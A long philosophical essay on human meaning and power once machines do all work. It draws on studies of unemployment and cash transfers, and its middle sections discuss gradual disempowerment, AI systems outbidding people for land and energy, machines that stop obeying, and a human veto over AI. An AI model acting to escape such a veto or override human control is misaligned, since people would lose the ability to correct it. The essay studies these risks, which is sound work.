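In the *Politics*, reprinted in *The Complete Aristotle*, Aristotle says that leisure is better than work and is the purpose of it. He argues that a busy man is always pursuing something he doesn't yet have, whereas happiness belongs to people who have leisure. He considered amusement a medicine for people who are tired from work, and found it inconceivable that it could be the purpose of life. He therefore recommended studying some subjects purely so that one can spend one's leisure in intellectual activity. He also thought that the Spartans, who had trained only for war, declined in peacetime because they didn't know how to use leisure.

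The citizens Aristotle wrote for had slaves to do the work. He defended slavery, but he remarked that masters would not need slaves if shuttles could weave by themselves. Machines that did all the work would therefore remove the worst feature of his ideal of leisure, its reliance on slavery. It would still be uncertain whether most people would want that kind of leisure or be any good at it.

The economist John Maynard Keynes doubted that people freed from the need to work would live well, at least at first. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), he predicted that the struggle for subsistence could be over, or nearly over, within a hundred years if there were no important wars and the population didn't grow much. People would then face their "permanent problem" of how to use their freedom to live well. He dreaded the change because nature and custom had trained people to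 strive. He expected something like a general "nervous breakdown", similar to what he saw among wealthy men's wives, who had lost their traditional tasks and found nothing more amusing to do. He thought rich people with "no associations or duties or ties" had mostly failed at leisure too. He gave no figures to support these impressions. To put the problem off, he suggested a fifteen-hour week.

Rich countries haven't yet tried living without producing. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, working hours stopped falling in the 1980s, and the well-off took most of the gains in productivity after that.

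Keynes would also have disagreed with the project view. He makes fun of the "purposive" man, who doesn't love his cat but only his cat's kittens, and in fact only the kittens' kittens. This man seeks a "spurious and delusive immortality" by always shifting his interest to the future. Keynes hoped that people who no longer had to provide for themselves would learn to enjoy things directly. A tradition in which everyone works for the next generation and nobody enjoys anything would indeed be pointless. But a violin teacher can enjoy a lesson and also hope that her pupil will teach one day.

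### Games and reasons to act

The philosopher Bernard Suits thought a life of games might be the best life. In *The Grasshopper* (1978), he takes the side of Aesop's grasshopper, who plays all summer while the ants work. Suits defines playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". A golfer wants the ball in the hole but won't carry it there, because then she wouldn't be playing golf.

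Suits imagines a utopia where machines supply everything, and argues that people there would have nothing left to do but play games. Someone who missed carpentry could build a house even though he could have one instantly. Someone who missed science could work on a question that the machines had already answered, like a crossword solver who refuses to look up the solution. Suits finds this attractive because we do instrumental work for the sake of something else, and games would remain once all that work was done. But near the end of the book, its main character, the Grasshopper, expects that most people will find life worthless unless they can believe they are doing something useful.

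Danaher is more hopeful. In *Automation and Utopia* (2019), he argues that paid work, as we now organise it, is bad for most people because it gives employers power over them, is often insecure and takes over the rest of their lives. He would be glad to see it go. He worries more that machines will also take over discovery and moral problem-solving, leaving human effort with little part in producing what is good in the world. People could try to keep up by merging with the machines, but Danaher prefers what he calls a virtual utopia, in which they stop competing and devote themselves to games and other lower-stakes pursuits. He argues that people can still develop skills, friendships and good character this way.

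A retreat of this kind suits the kept but active people better than the idle ones, who have games but no long undertakings. It also concedes a lot, because a difficult skill doesn't replace being useful to others. A doctor who learns to play chess superbly after machines take over medicine still has a skill to be proud of, but she no longer relieves people's pain. Patients benefit because the machines are better at it, and she couldn't reasonably want more people to be sick so that she could feel useful.

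In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Nick Bostrom distinguishes shallow redundancy, in which people lose their jobs, from deep redundancy, in which they lose every practical reason to act. In shallow redundancy, people may still have to exercise to stay fit, study to learn and tidy up to have a pleasant home. In deep redundancy, a pill could keep them as fit as running does, and a machine that knew their taste could choose their clothes better than they could.

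Bostrom doesn't think this would make life empty. There would still be pleasure, absorbing experiences and activities worth doing for their own sake, and people could give themselves goals and make it hard to abandon them. Some practical reasons to act would also remain, because some goals require a particular person to act. If your friend wants you at her wedding, you can't send a robot instead, and if you promised your father that you would look after his grave yourself, hiring a gardener wouldn't keep the promise. These reasons come from people caring about one another, so they don't have to be invented as they would for a game. Even idle people would have some.

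The distinction limits what we can learn from people who are out of work today. An unemployed man still has to exercise to stay fit. He, the pensioner and the refugee in a camp have reached shallow redundancy at most, and nobody has studied people who have gone beyond it.

### An unemployed village

In the winter of 1931–32, Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld, Hans Zeisel and their colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village of about 1,500 people whose textile mill had closed. Roughly three-quarters of the families lived on unemployment relief. The researchers visited homes, collected records of how people spent their days, and went through the accounts of the library and local clubs, but they had no comparison group.

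The villagers had much more free time than before but did less with it. Library loans fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though borrowing had become free. Men walked slowly, stopped often and could barely say what they had done all day. The team judged about 70 per cent of the families to be resigned, meaning they kept their households going but made no plans and expected nothing. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) quotes one woman as saying that the day she went back to the factory would be the happiest of her life, and "not only for the money".

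Most studies of unemployment look at people whose neighbours still have jobs. In Marienthal nearly everyone lost work together, and many still became apathetic. But they were also very poor. The families the researchers considered unbroken had on average about 34 schillings a month for each adult, while the most apathetic had about 19. Low income may have caused much of the apathy, though apathetic families may also have been worse at finding extra money. The rules also discouraged activity, since the authorities could stop a man's relief if he helped to fell trees in return for firewood. People kept as dependents would be comfortable and free to do such work, so we can learn little from Marienthal about whether they would become apathetic without jobs.

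### Work compared with equal cash

Hussam and colleagues studied the effects of a job separately from the effects of its pay in the camps in Bangladesh where Rohingya refugees from Myanmar live, and where formal employment is illegal for them. They randomly assigned 745 adults, by camp block, to one of three groups for eight weeks. One group got work on about three days a week, for a total of 450 taka (about $5.30) a week. On each working day, they walked around their block four times and recorded what their neighbours were doing, which took about two and a half hours. The cash group received the same 450 taka for answering a five-minute weekly survey, and a control group received 50 taka for the same survey.

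The main outcome was an index that combined depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, sense of control and sense of stability. Compared with the control group, the workers' index rose by 0.21 units, while the cash group's rose by 0.06, which was not statistically significant. The severity of depression fell by 0.24 standard deviations among the workers. In a separate trial in the same camps, a year of weekly counselling had reduced it by 0.15. After the eight weeks, about 70 per cent of the workers were willing to work another week without pay, and more than half turned down 200 taka for an easier task to do so. But life satisfaction rose significantly with either work or cash.

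Why the job helped is less clear. Giving some workers a calendar with their workdays marked made no difference, though a job gives the week some structure even without one. Workers had hardly any more conversations than the cash group, and people who had been most idle before didn't benefit more than others. The clearest difference was in how valuable people felt to their families, which rose by 0.11 standard deviations with work and fell by 0.06 with cash, though the estimated fall was too uncertain to rely on. Men accounted for almost all of the gap. Women felt more valuable to their families whether they got work or cash.

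The families received the same amount of money either way, so the men apparently valued having earned it. Machines that would feed everybody regardless could hand out wages, but it is hard to see how people could feel they had earned the money without being deceived. However, the community was conservative and expected men to be breadwinners. Boys who grew up where nobody had ever been a breadwinner might not miss the role.

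Only 11 per cent of the people in the study had worked in the previous month, so in that respect the camp resembles a society without work. But its residents had fled mass killing, 78 per cent met the test for depression, and they hadn't chosen idleness. They also had reason to think the job was useful, since the researchers told them that better data would help aid organisations serve the camp. If they had known that a camera could do the counting perfectly, they might have felt differently about walking around in the heat. Hussam and colleagues warn against applying their results to other settings.

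### A thousand dollars a month

In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (2024), Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues tested what happens when people get money whether or not they work. They followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. A thousand of them, chosen at random, received $1,000 a month for three years, and the rest received $50 a month. The larger payments added about 40 per cent to an average household's income.

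The people who received $1,000 worked one or two hours a week less than the others, and 4.1 percentage points fewer of them were in the labour market. They spent most of the extra time on leisure. The estimates were precise enough to rule out even small increases in the time they spent on childcare, exercise or improving themselves. They became more interested in starting businesses but weren't significantly more likely to start one. Their well-being was higher in the first year, but from the second year on there was no significant difference.

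These results are discouraging for anyone who expects people to use free time to learn something like astronomy, but an hour or two a week isn't enough for that. Most of the recipients also still had jobs, and had good reason to keep them because they knew the money would stop after three years. The fading of the gains suggests that people get used to having more money, but it is much weaker evidence about whether they would get used to having nothing they needed to do.

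*New Research*, a web page summarising papers from the same trial, reports some evidence that the recipients came to see work as more important for individuals and for society. So in a society still organised around work, money alone may do little to change what people think work is for.

### Retirement and stigma

Pensioners are the largest group of people whom hardly anyone blames for not working. In *Changing Identity* (2014), Clemens Hetschko, Andreas Knabe and Ronnie Schöb used a long-running German survey to follow people into retirement. On average, people who retired from a job were about as satisfied with their lives afterwards as before. People who had been unemployed for a long time became substantially more satisfied when they retired, although they had no job before or after. Their explanation is that society expects people of working age to work but doesn't expect it of pensioners,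 so people who were unemployed no longer feel they are failing once they retire.

If they are right, some of the misery of unemployment would disappear in a world where nobody was expected to work. Andrew Clark's *Unemployment as a Social Norm* (2003) supports this, finding in British survey data that unemployed people were better off psychologically when more people in their region or household were also out of work. Neither study was an experiment, and both compare people within societies where most adults work. Pensioners can also look back on forty years of useful work, which people in the kept worlds could not.

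Retirement doesn't suit everybody either. Maria Fitzpatrick and Timothy Moore's *The Mortality Effects of Retirement* (2018) examines American deaths around the age of 62, when people can first claim a public pension and about a third do so at once. Deaths among men rose by about 2 per cent just after that birthday, which the paper links to men leaving work and changing how they live. The rise is small, but leaving work evidently harms some men even when retirement is comfortable and respectable.

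### What machines could supply

Work usually provides an income, a structure for the day, standing among other people and a sense of being needed. Machines could easily supply the income. They could also draw up timetables, though people with something to attend, such as a rehearsal or a service, hardly need that help. The calendars in the Rohingya camps suggest that a timetable alone does little good.

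Status is harder to supply because it depends on other people, and no machine can put everyone above average. But the evidence from the German pensioners suggests that much of the harm comes from having a despised position, and nobody would be despised for not working if nobody worked. People would probably still compete over other things, such as who sings best, and some would do badly. But losing a singing contest, unlike losing a job, needn't deprive anyone of the respect that everybody else gets.

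The feeling of being needed would be the hardest thing for machines to give people. They could deliberately leave some work undone, such as watering the gardens, so that the flowers would die unless people looked after them. If people knew that the machines would step in before anything serious happened, they would be playing a game in Suits's sense, and they might enjoy it. If they didn't know, their sense of being needed would rest on a deception, like that of the scientists whose discoveries the machines secretly stage. The machines could also let real harm happen when people failed, but few of us would want children to go hungry so that adults could feel useful.

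People can need one another even if they produce nothing. The refugees ranked themselves by their value to their families, and a family can value someone who earns nothing. A lonely man may want his brother's company even if a machine is better at conversation. People don't have to be the best at anything to be needed in this way, though the need would weaken if others came to prefer the machines' company.

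### Care, teaching and upbringing

Much of what people do for each other has never been part of the market. Kandiyali describes a feminist objection to Marx, that he thought of production as making objects, traditionally men's work, and left out housework and childcare. If those activities count as production, losing the market would end only part of human work.

The Marienthal study found that only the men in the village had lost their sense of time. The researchers described the women as unpaid rather than truly unemployed, because they still had households to run. The women were not content, and many wanted to go back to the mill, but they still had work that mattered to someone.

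*The Impact of Unconditional Cash Transfers on Parenting and Children* (Krause, Rhodes and colleagues, 2025) found that parents in the American trial who received $1,000 a month spent more on their children and reported being better parents, for instance by supervising them more closely. Yet Vivalt and colleagues found no increase in the time recipients spent on childcare. Parents may have paid closer attention in the same number of hours, or just described themselves more favourably. Either way, the extra money didn't lead them to replace a job with raising children.

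If people had no jobs, whether they went on raising and teaching children would depend partly on how much of that work machines did. A machine might teach reading better than most parents do, and might care for a child at night without losing its temper. Bostrom, who uses parenting as one of his test cases, thinks a child's attachment to a particular parent could still give that parent a reason to do some of the work in person. But children become attached to whoever feeds, comforts and teaches them. If machines did all of that from birth, a child might have no special need for her parents, and they would lose one of the few ways of being needed that doesn't depend on having a job.

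## Can people who produce nothing keep control?

Nobody needs the governing owners' work, but they still vote on what the machines do. If people always lost control once nobody needed their work, the owners' world would turn into one of the kept worlds, and anyone who held the agency view would have to condemn economic obsolescence itself. But if people can keep control by some other means, humanity could survive on the agency view even if people produced nothing.

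### Why being needed gives people influence

Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, and firms need them as workers and customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence is a large part of why governments and firms serve people's interests at all. People also deliberately influence them, for instance by voting or boycotting a brand. But the everyday need for people's cooperation may matter more, and it is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

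People earn wages and spend them, so firms make what people want. Consumer spending is about 70 per cent of American GDP. If AI systems did the work, most wages would stop, and unless people had another income, firms would have less and less reason to make things for them. AI systems might also take over decisions about what to buy and where to invest.

Culture has depended on people too, because ideas and customs could spread only through human beings. The Shakers, for example, an American sect that forbids sex, have almost died out. Even a vicious ideology could last only if enough people survived to carry it on. If machines wrote, read and passed on most of what circulates, an ideology could spread no matter how much it harmed people.

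Governments have had to consider that soldiers and officials might refuse orders. The August 1991 coup in Moscow collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the parliament building. States that needed skilled workers also had to educate them, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped turn South Korea and Taiwan into democracies. A government with automated police and tax revenue from AI companies would not need soldiers or have to educate workers.

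Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing the machines and paying everyone an income would not make up for what people lost in the economy. People would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on them for its revenue. This can happen without anyone planning it, because firms that insist on human managers lose business to firms that don't, and countries that insist on human officials may fall behind their rivals.

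In the milder outcome, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are rich but have less and less influence over the economy. They compare this to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art may reach more people than ever but who have little power in the countries around them. The kept but active people live in this kind of world. In the worse outcome, absolute disempowerment, AI systems outbid people for land and energy until people struggle to afford food. If the mechanism works as described, the comfortable kept worlds may not last, because their inhabitants have no more leverage than the people who go hungry.

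However, being needed has never been enough to give people power. Planters in the American South depended on enslaved people's labour but gave them no say. Workers gained influence where they could refuse to work and survive. In an automated economy, people would therefore lose influence by losing the power to strike, and Restrepo's model gives an idea of how fast they would lose that power.

### What a strike would cost

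Before AGI, human labour and computing power multiply each other in Restrepo's model, so that if nobody works, nothing gets made. Once machines can do all the essential work, the two simply add up. If $Q$ and $H$ are again the machines' computing power and the amount it would take to replace everybody, and $A$ is what one unit of computing power produces, total output in the simplest version is

$$Y = A(Q + H)$$

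Restrepo doesn't discuss strikes, but the output lost in one follows from this equation. If everyone stopped working, output would fall to $AQ$, a loss of $H/(Q+H)$. The same fraction limits the share of income going to wages. A general strike would cut output by half if the machines had as much computing power as all the workers combined, but by only one per cent if they had ninety-nine times as much. In the second case, the owners of the machines could wait out the strike for as long as they liked.

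Restrepo argues that people can't count on keeping some essential job, even though a poor country can usually find something to export. If only people did that job, the supply of everything else would keep growing while the job stood still and held the economy back. Sooner or later it would be worth giving that job to machines too. This conclusion doesn't depend on exactly how different kinds of work combine. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian's *Discussion* (2025), a comment on his chapter, praises his description of production as both simple and general.

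It depends on his premises, though. He assumes that computing power grows endlessly and that enough of it can do any job, including physical work and therapy. He also assumes competitive markets, in which resources go where they produce most and everyone receives what their contribution is worth.

Restrepo's claim that total wages would not fall below their level before AGI rests on a thought experiment. A group of workers could set up a zone without AGI and produce as much as they did before. If an efficient economy employs them elsewhere, their work must be worth at least that much there. Restrepo admits that the argument fails if production needs other scarce resources, such as land, because the people in the zone would have to compete with the AGI economy for them. He thinks the damage would be limited, partly because AGI would help expand the supply of land and energy. But competition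 for land and energy drives people into poverty in the worse outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe.

In Restrepo's model, output is the same whether one person owns every computer or everyone has an equal share. He suggests a universal income or public ownership but doesn't model either, and he assumes that owners can keep what they own. So the model gives a good reason to think that people would lose the leverage they get from working, but it doesn't show that they would lose control.

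Some economists doubt that people would lose even that leverage. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that machines find it hard to do things a toddler finds easy, such as crossing a cluttered room, although they play chess superbly. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) supposes that machines can do all the cognitive work, $X_c$, but that only people can do some essential physical work, $X_p$. If output is

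$$Y = B\,X_c^{1-\beta}X_p^{\beta}$$

where $B$ stands for the level of technology, then workers go on receiving the share $\beta$ of all income, however much computing power there is. If $\beta$ is 0.2, they get a fifth for ever. They would also keep the full power of a general strike, since output is zero if nobody does the physical work. The share stays exactly constant only with this particular equation, but the more important assumption is that robots will never be able to do the work. People who wanted permanent control would be taking a big risk if they relied on robots staying clumsy.

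People might also still be needed to check the work of AI systems. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that if AI systems do more and more work without enough human oversight, much of that work will only look valuable and will reduce the economy's capital. But the people needed might be a few thousand auditors, and if they went on strike, they would not necessarily demand anything for everyone else.

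Workers are still very far from producing nothing. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' pay has stayed at around 60 per cent of American GDP for over a century. Workers can still bargain over AI by refusing to work, as Hollywood's screenwriters did in 2023.

### Governments that live on oil

No government has ever managed without its people's work, but some have managed almost without their taxes. Political scientists call these rentier states, and most of them get their revenue from oil. If governments listen to people because they need tax revenue, oil should be bad for democracy.

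*Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) compared 113 countries using yearly data from 1971 to 1997. After allowing for income and other factors, it found that countries that exported a lot of oil were much more likely to be authoritarian, and not only in the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of other commodities did not.

Ross tested three explanations and found some support for each. A government with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people have less reason to demand a say. It can also spend more on police and soldiers. And growth that comes from oil may not bring the social changes, such as a more skilled workforce, that usually promote democracy. All three could apply to a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

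Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *A Reappraisal of the Resource Curse*, came to the opposite conclusion, finding no sign that dependence on oil and minerals undermined democracy or made transitions to democracy less complete. Comparisons between countries can mislead because countries differ in many ways besides oil. Saudi Arabia, for instance, was already an absolute monarchy when oil was discovered there in 1938. Most earlier studies also started long after the exporters had begun selling oil or minerals, so they couldn't show what these countries were like before. Haber and Menaldo put together long historical series and compared each country with itself as its dependence on these resources rose and fell. They measured that dependence partly by the percentage of government revenue that came from resources.

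Other researchers have failed to find the effect. In *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent tried several measures of democracy and methods of following countries over time, and found no robust long-run effect of oil income per person. *Is Russia Cursed by Oil?* reports Thad Dunning's finding that the oil-rich countries of Latin America have on average been more democratic than their neighbours. Venezuela, for example, held competitive elections for decades after 1958, while soldiers seized power in much of the continent.

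In *The Big Oil Change* (2014), Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen went back to Haber and Menaldo's data and argued that oil began to hinder democracy only after the 1970s. Before the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit, but during that decade many governments nationalised their oil and started to collect the profit themselves. If that is right, the harm comes from governments having the money, and a long data series that mixes the two periods would hide that harm.

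The dispute isn't settled, but Haber and Menaldo's method seems better suited to showing what oil does to a country. Their result should make us less confident that a government without taxpayers stops listening to its people. It is less reassuring about AI, because every oil state still needed human soldiers, clerks and engineers, even if it hired some of them abroad, and so none of these studies covered a government that needed nobody. Norway may be the most useful example. It had long been a stable democracy, with its people in control of the state, when it found oil in the North Sea in 1969, and it is still one today.

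### Humanity as a retired species

The economist Robin Hanson is less worried about people losing the ability to earn a living. In *The Age of Em* (2016), he imagines an economy run by computer emulations of human brains, which work so fast and cheaply that ordinary people can't compete. He compares these people to retirees, who live on pensions and investments. Today's workers could band together and take retirees' savings, but they rarely try. Hanson thinks this is because workers rely on the same laws and banks to protect their own property, so making exceptions would be risky for them.

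Pensioners can influence laws as well as keep their savings. In 1988 the American Congress expanded public health insurance for the elderly and charged better-off pensioners extra to pay for it. In August 1989 angry pensioners surrounded the car of Dan Rostenkowski, chair of the House tax committee, and Congress repealed most of the law before the end of the year. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argues in *How Policies Make Citizens* (2003) that public pensions helped make elderly Americans so politically active by giving them money, free time and something to defend. This suggests that people can live on state payments without becoming powerless.

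But workers have reasons to be good to pensioners that machines would not have. A forty-year-old worker who votes to cut pensions is cutting the one she expects to receive when she is old. She probably has parents who would have to move in with her if they lost their income. She may also think that pensioners earned their money by doing the same sort of work she does. No AI system expects to become a human being, and after a few generations without work, nobody alive would have earned their income by working.

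Pensioners are also weaker when the people who control the money don't expect to need the same pensions. During the Greek debt crisis, governments repeatedly cut pensions because foreign lenders, including the International Monetary Fund, insisted on it. Pensioners voted in Greek elections, but those elections couldn't remove the lenders.

Hanson's own explanation doesn't depend on workers growing old, so these points don't refute it. Its weakness is that people have often respected one another's property while taking somebody else's. Settlers in North America recorded their deeds carefully and went to court over boundary fences, on land that they or their government had taken from Native Americans. AI systems could likewise respect one another's contracts but not those of humans, who would be easy to tell apart from AIs.

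The governing owners are in a different position because they don't have to persuade a separate class of workers to keep paying them. The machines do the work and obey the vote, and as long as they do, the owners need no leverage over them. The owners would lose control if the machines stopped obeying, or if a small group of people found a way to make the machines obey only them. In the past, anyone who wanted to seize a country needed help from thousands of others, many of whom could refuse, but with obedient machines a handful of people might be enough.

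### Would people put up with it?

Stories of gradual decline tend to leave out the people who would fight it. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes this criticism of Kulveit and colleagues, in whose account each change makes the next one easier and meets little resistance. But people form opinions about new technology, organise, and sometimes riot. English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt companies' training data. Jedlička adds that many of the workers now under threat are highly skilled professionals, who may find it easier to organise than weavers did.

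He also doubts that the same thing would happen everywhere. The European Union has strong traditions of regulating markets and protecting workers, the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control over companies, and the United States has mostly preferred voluntary rules. People who grow fond of an AI companion may defend the technology, while others may resent anything that seems to limit their freedom, and he expects the two groups to come into conflict. He thinks the expectation of very powerful AI could cause an upheaval before anyone has built it.

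This is a fair criticism of any forecast in which people slide into dependence without noticing. Kulveit and colleagues discuss protest, but mainly to say that a state with advanced AI could predict it and shut it down. Jedlička is surely right that much could happen before a state could do that.

Jedlička's examples are not especially encouraging, though. The British government sent soldiers against the Luddites and made breaking a stocking frame a capital crime, and the looms stayed in use. Resistance also works best while the people resisting are still needed. A strike by doctors or programmers would hurt a government now, but it would matter little if machines did all the medicine and programming. So his argument gives us a reason to expect a struggle during the transition, and perhaps some gains for people from it. We can infer much less from it about whether they could keep those gains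 afterward. He acknowledges that a failed uprising might entrench the existing order for decades, and that events could follow the gradual story for a long time before anything interrupted them.

### When the loss is permanent

People have often lost power and regained it, so losing influence doesn't by itself mean the end of human control. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* proposes calling disempowerment permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence over where civilisation is going and every realistic means of getting it back has gone for good.

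On this proposal, a city that lets an AI system run its water supply has given up little control if the council can change the system's instructions or go back to human engineers. But a series of such decisions, each sensible, could add up to a large loss of control. If the engineers retired and nobody trained new ones, the council might keep its legal authority over the water but lose the practical ability to use it.

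The proposal also makes it harder to claim that the loss of control is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that failing to recover by a certain date doesn't prove recovery is impossible. Poland had no state in 1900, but regained one in 1918. Anyone who claims that people will never regain control has to explain what would stop them.

Historians can sensibly use the standard that control is lost once no realistic way back remains, but people who want to prevent the loss need an earlier test, because by the time anyone could show this, it would be too late to act. A more useful test is whether people can still reverse a particular decision, which they could check by occasionally reversing one. If the governing owners went a century without overruling the machines, nobody would know whether they still could.

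### What could replace labour as a source of power

Ownership is the most familiar way to live well without working. Landowners did so for centuries, but they relied on other people to run the courts and serve as soldiers. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's point that even England's landed aristocracy, which started from a very strong position, lost power to entrepreneurs during the industrial revolution. When an economy grows fast, the owners of new sources of wealth can overtake the owners of old ones.

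Ordinary people could also lose their shares by selling them. In the early 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold their vouchers for a little cash, and within a few years a small number of businessmen controlled much of Russian industry. To keep control as owners, people would need shares that nobody could sell, and a claim to new machines as well as old ones.

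A share that is only a payment from the government is even weaker. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982. In 2016 the governor roughly halved it to help fill a hole in the budget. The state's supreme court ruled that he was entitled to do so, though Alaskans could at least vote against him.

Voting has better evidence behind it as a way for people to keep control without working. Pensioners have left the workforce for good, yet they can make elected governments do what they want. Norway suggests that an established democracy can survive a huge income that doesn't come from its citizens' work. But in both cases most adults were still working. Kuwait is closer to a society whose citizens produce nothing. Its citizens pay no income tax and foreigners do most of the work, yet for decades it had the most outspoken elected parliament in the Gulf. In May 2024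 the emir dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens could not put pressure on him by withholding taxes, and a strike by them would not have stopped oil production.

Voters could also keep the vote but stop deciding for themselves how to use it. Krook imagines people letting an AI system tell them whom to vote for, just as it chooses their dinner. If nearly everyone did this, AI systems would in effect choose the people who are supposed to control them, even if every vote were counted honestly.

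That leaves a veto, meaning a power to stop the machines from doing something, which they cannot get around. In principle, it is the best replacement for labour. A strike works because other people need the strikers' work. If nobody needs people's work but everybody needs the machines', a population that can halt the machines has the same kind of power, and perhaps more of it. It would also have some protection against a small group that tried to take over, provided that no small group could use the veto alone or switch it off. (How to write such a power into law is a separate problem.)

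But a veto has the least evidence behind it. People have not yet tried to restrain machines that could outwit them. Kulveit and colleagues warn that the more an oversight rule costs, the harder firms and governments will try to get round it. A country that often stopped its machines might fall behind one that never did, so rival countries would probably have to agree on similar rules. People would also have to be able to use the veto without endangering themselves. If the governing owners had forgotten how to grow food, switching off all the machines would starve them, so everybody would know that any threat to do so was a bluff. They would need to be able to stop one mine or power station while the rest kept running, or to hand its work to a different system.

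None of these arrangements is safe alone. Ownership gives people an income but relies on somebody to enforce it, and a vote achieves little if the losers can ignore the result. A working veto would help enforce both. People who hold the agency view therefore don't have to reject economic obsolescence itself, because neither Restrepo's model nor the history of oil shows that people who produce nothing must lose control. But the view does give people a strong reason to establish a working veto while they can still strike for it.

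## Has humanity ended, or does it continue badly?

Suppose nobody secures a working veto in time, and people end up as dependents who produce nothing. Ruth and Omar, two visitors from our own century, are both appalled by how these people live. Ruth says that humanity died out generations ago and that machines are looking after what it left behind. Omar says that humanity is still there, in a terrible state. Even if they agree on every fact about how these people live, they disagree about more than a word, because humanity might still be saved only if Omar is right.

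### What constitutes humanity and what gives it value

Finneron-Burns distinguishes between features that may constitute humanity, so that humanity ends without them, and features that may only give it value, so that without them humanity continues but we lose a reason to preserve it. Similarly, a banknote that the bank has withdrawn is still a banknote, though it buys nothing, but it stops being one if it burns to ash. The distinction helps explain why Ruth and Omar disagree. Ruth thinks the idle people have lost something that constitutes humanity, while Omar thinks they have lost something that made it valuable.

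Philosophers often don't make clear which they mean. Frick, for instance, says that we have reason to make sure that humanity survives "in a flourishing state". Finneron-Burns points out that he could mean that humanity ends when flourishing does, or that it continues but is no longer worth preserving. On either reading, anyone who wanted to prevent the extinction of people who would all be miserable would need a reason that didn't depend on flourishing, whether for creating more unhappy human bodies after humanity had ended or for preserving a humanity that had lost its value.

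### Four cases and a definition

Finneron-Burns uses four imagined futures to test what "humanity" means. In one, a catastrophe leaves perhaps one man and one woman, who can feed themselves and have children but can't rebuild the population. Someone who judges outcomes by total happiness would prefer this to extinction, as long as the survivors' lives were good. Finneron-Burns suspects that most of us would ask what the point was, and that a few happy survivors would not console people who work to prevent extinction. She admits that nobody can say how many humans make up humanity, and she counts this against the idea that humanity is all living humans. But nobody can say how many grains make a heap of sand either, though a heap consists only of grains, so the lack of a clear minimum doesn't rule out that idea.

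In another future, a virus takes away everyone's ability to reason, and people can no longer use complex language, make art or discover anything. Finneron-Burns mentions a variant in which people depend on technology so heavily that they lose their intelligence. In a third future, a ruined climate or a totalitarian world government makes every life wretched. In the fourth, uploaded minds or conscious AI systems carry on science and culture after humans are gone. They live longer than we do, feel no physical pain and may well be flourishing.

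She thinks humanity has ended in all four futures. She defines humanity as human bodies with reason, culture and flourishing, and each future lacks at least one of these.

### Kept people under this definition

Finneron-Burns doesn't discuss people whom machines keep in comfort, but her definition fairly clearly implies that humanity survives among those who stay active. They have human bodies, they reason, and they play in orchestras and bring up children, although they control nothing that matters. Self-government is not part of her definition, and the totalitarian government in her third case ends humanity only because it makes people wretched. A defender of the agency view could try to bring self-government in by arguing that nobody flourishes under a power that people can't overrule. But that would also mean that nobody flourished under an absolute monarch, which is hard to believe of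 someone like Johann Sebastian Bach.

The kept and idle people are harder to classify, because whether they have reason depends on whether having it requires using it. The people in Finneron-Burns's virus example are no longer capable of art and science, whereas idle people have only stopped doing them. A lifetime without effort might leave an adult unable to follow a proof. But her descendants will still be born with brains like ours unless someone alters their genes or a very long time passes.

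Children can also achieve a lot with little help from adults. In the late 1970s, Nicaragua began bringing deaf children together in schools in Managua. Most had grown up without a language they shared with others. Their teachers concentrated on spoken Spanish and lip-reading, but the children made up signs among themselves, and younger pupils developed these into a full language. So even several idle generations might do little lasting damage to what people are capable of.

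The idle people have inherited plenty of culture, though they hardly add to it. Whether they flourish depends on which theory of well-being is right.

| | Human bodies | Reason | Culture | Flourishing | Has humanity ended? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny remnant | Very few | Yes | Unlikely to progress | Unlikely | Yes |
| Virus | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Universal misery | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | No | Yes |
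| Machine successors | No | Yes | Yes | Perhaps | Yes |
| Kept but active people | Yes | Yes | Yes | Probably | No |
| Kept and idle people | Yes | Yes, mostly unused | Inherited | Disputed | Unclear |

### What goes wrong if value is part of the definition

Finneron-Burns recommends her definition partly because it reflects what many people find valuable about humans. This combines what humanity is with what makes it valuable, which she began by separating, and the universal misery case shows why that is a mistake. On her definition, the totalitarian government would leave no humanity to rescue, and humanity would return from extinction if the government fell and people's lives improved. That is as odd as saying that humanity would return if kind machines handed control back to people. Flourishing is better understood as something that gives humanity value.

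She makes the same mistake about machine successors. She concludes that it would be no better for intelligent life to continue without humans than for humans to go extinct, but that doesn't follow from the definition. Omar could agree that the machines are not part of humanity and still prefer a universe full of happy machines to an empty one.

Ruth has a related problem. Derek Parfit described people who think that the mere sum of happiness has little value and that what matters is science, art and progress towards a just world. Finneron-Burns says that such people should think the virus no better than extinction, since either would destroy everything they care about. If Ruth is one of them, and thinks that science, art and justice have gone from the idle world for good, she should not mind if an asteroid painlessly killed everybody in it. Hardly anyone would accept that, and if Ruth doesn't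 either, she has to admit that much of what matters is still there, such as people's love for their children, even if she refuses to call it humanity.

### Kojève's contented animals

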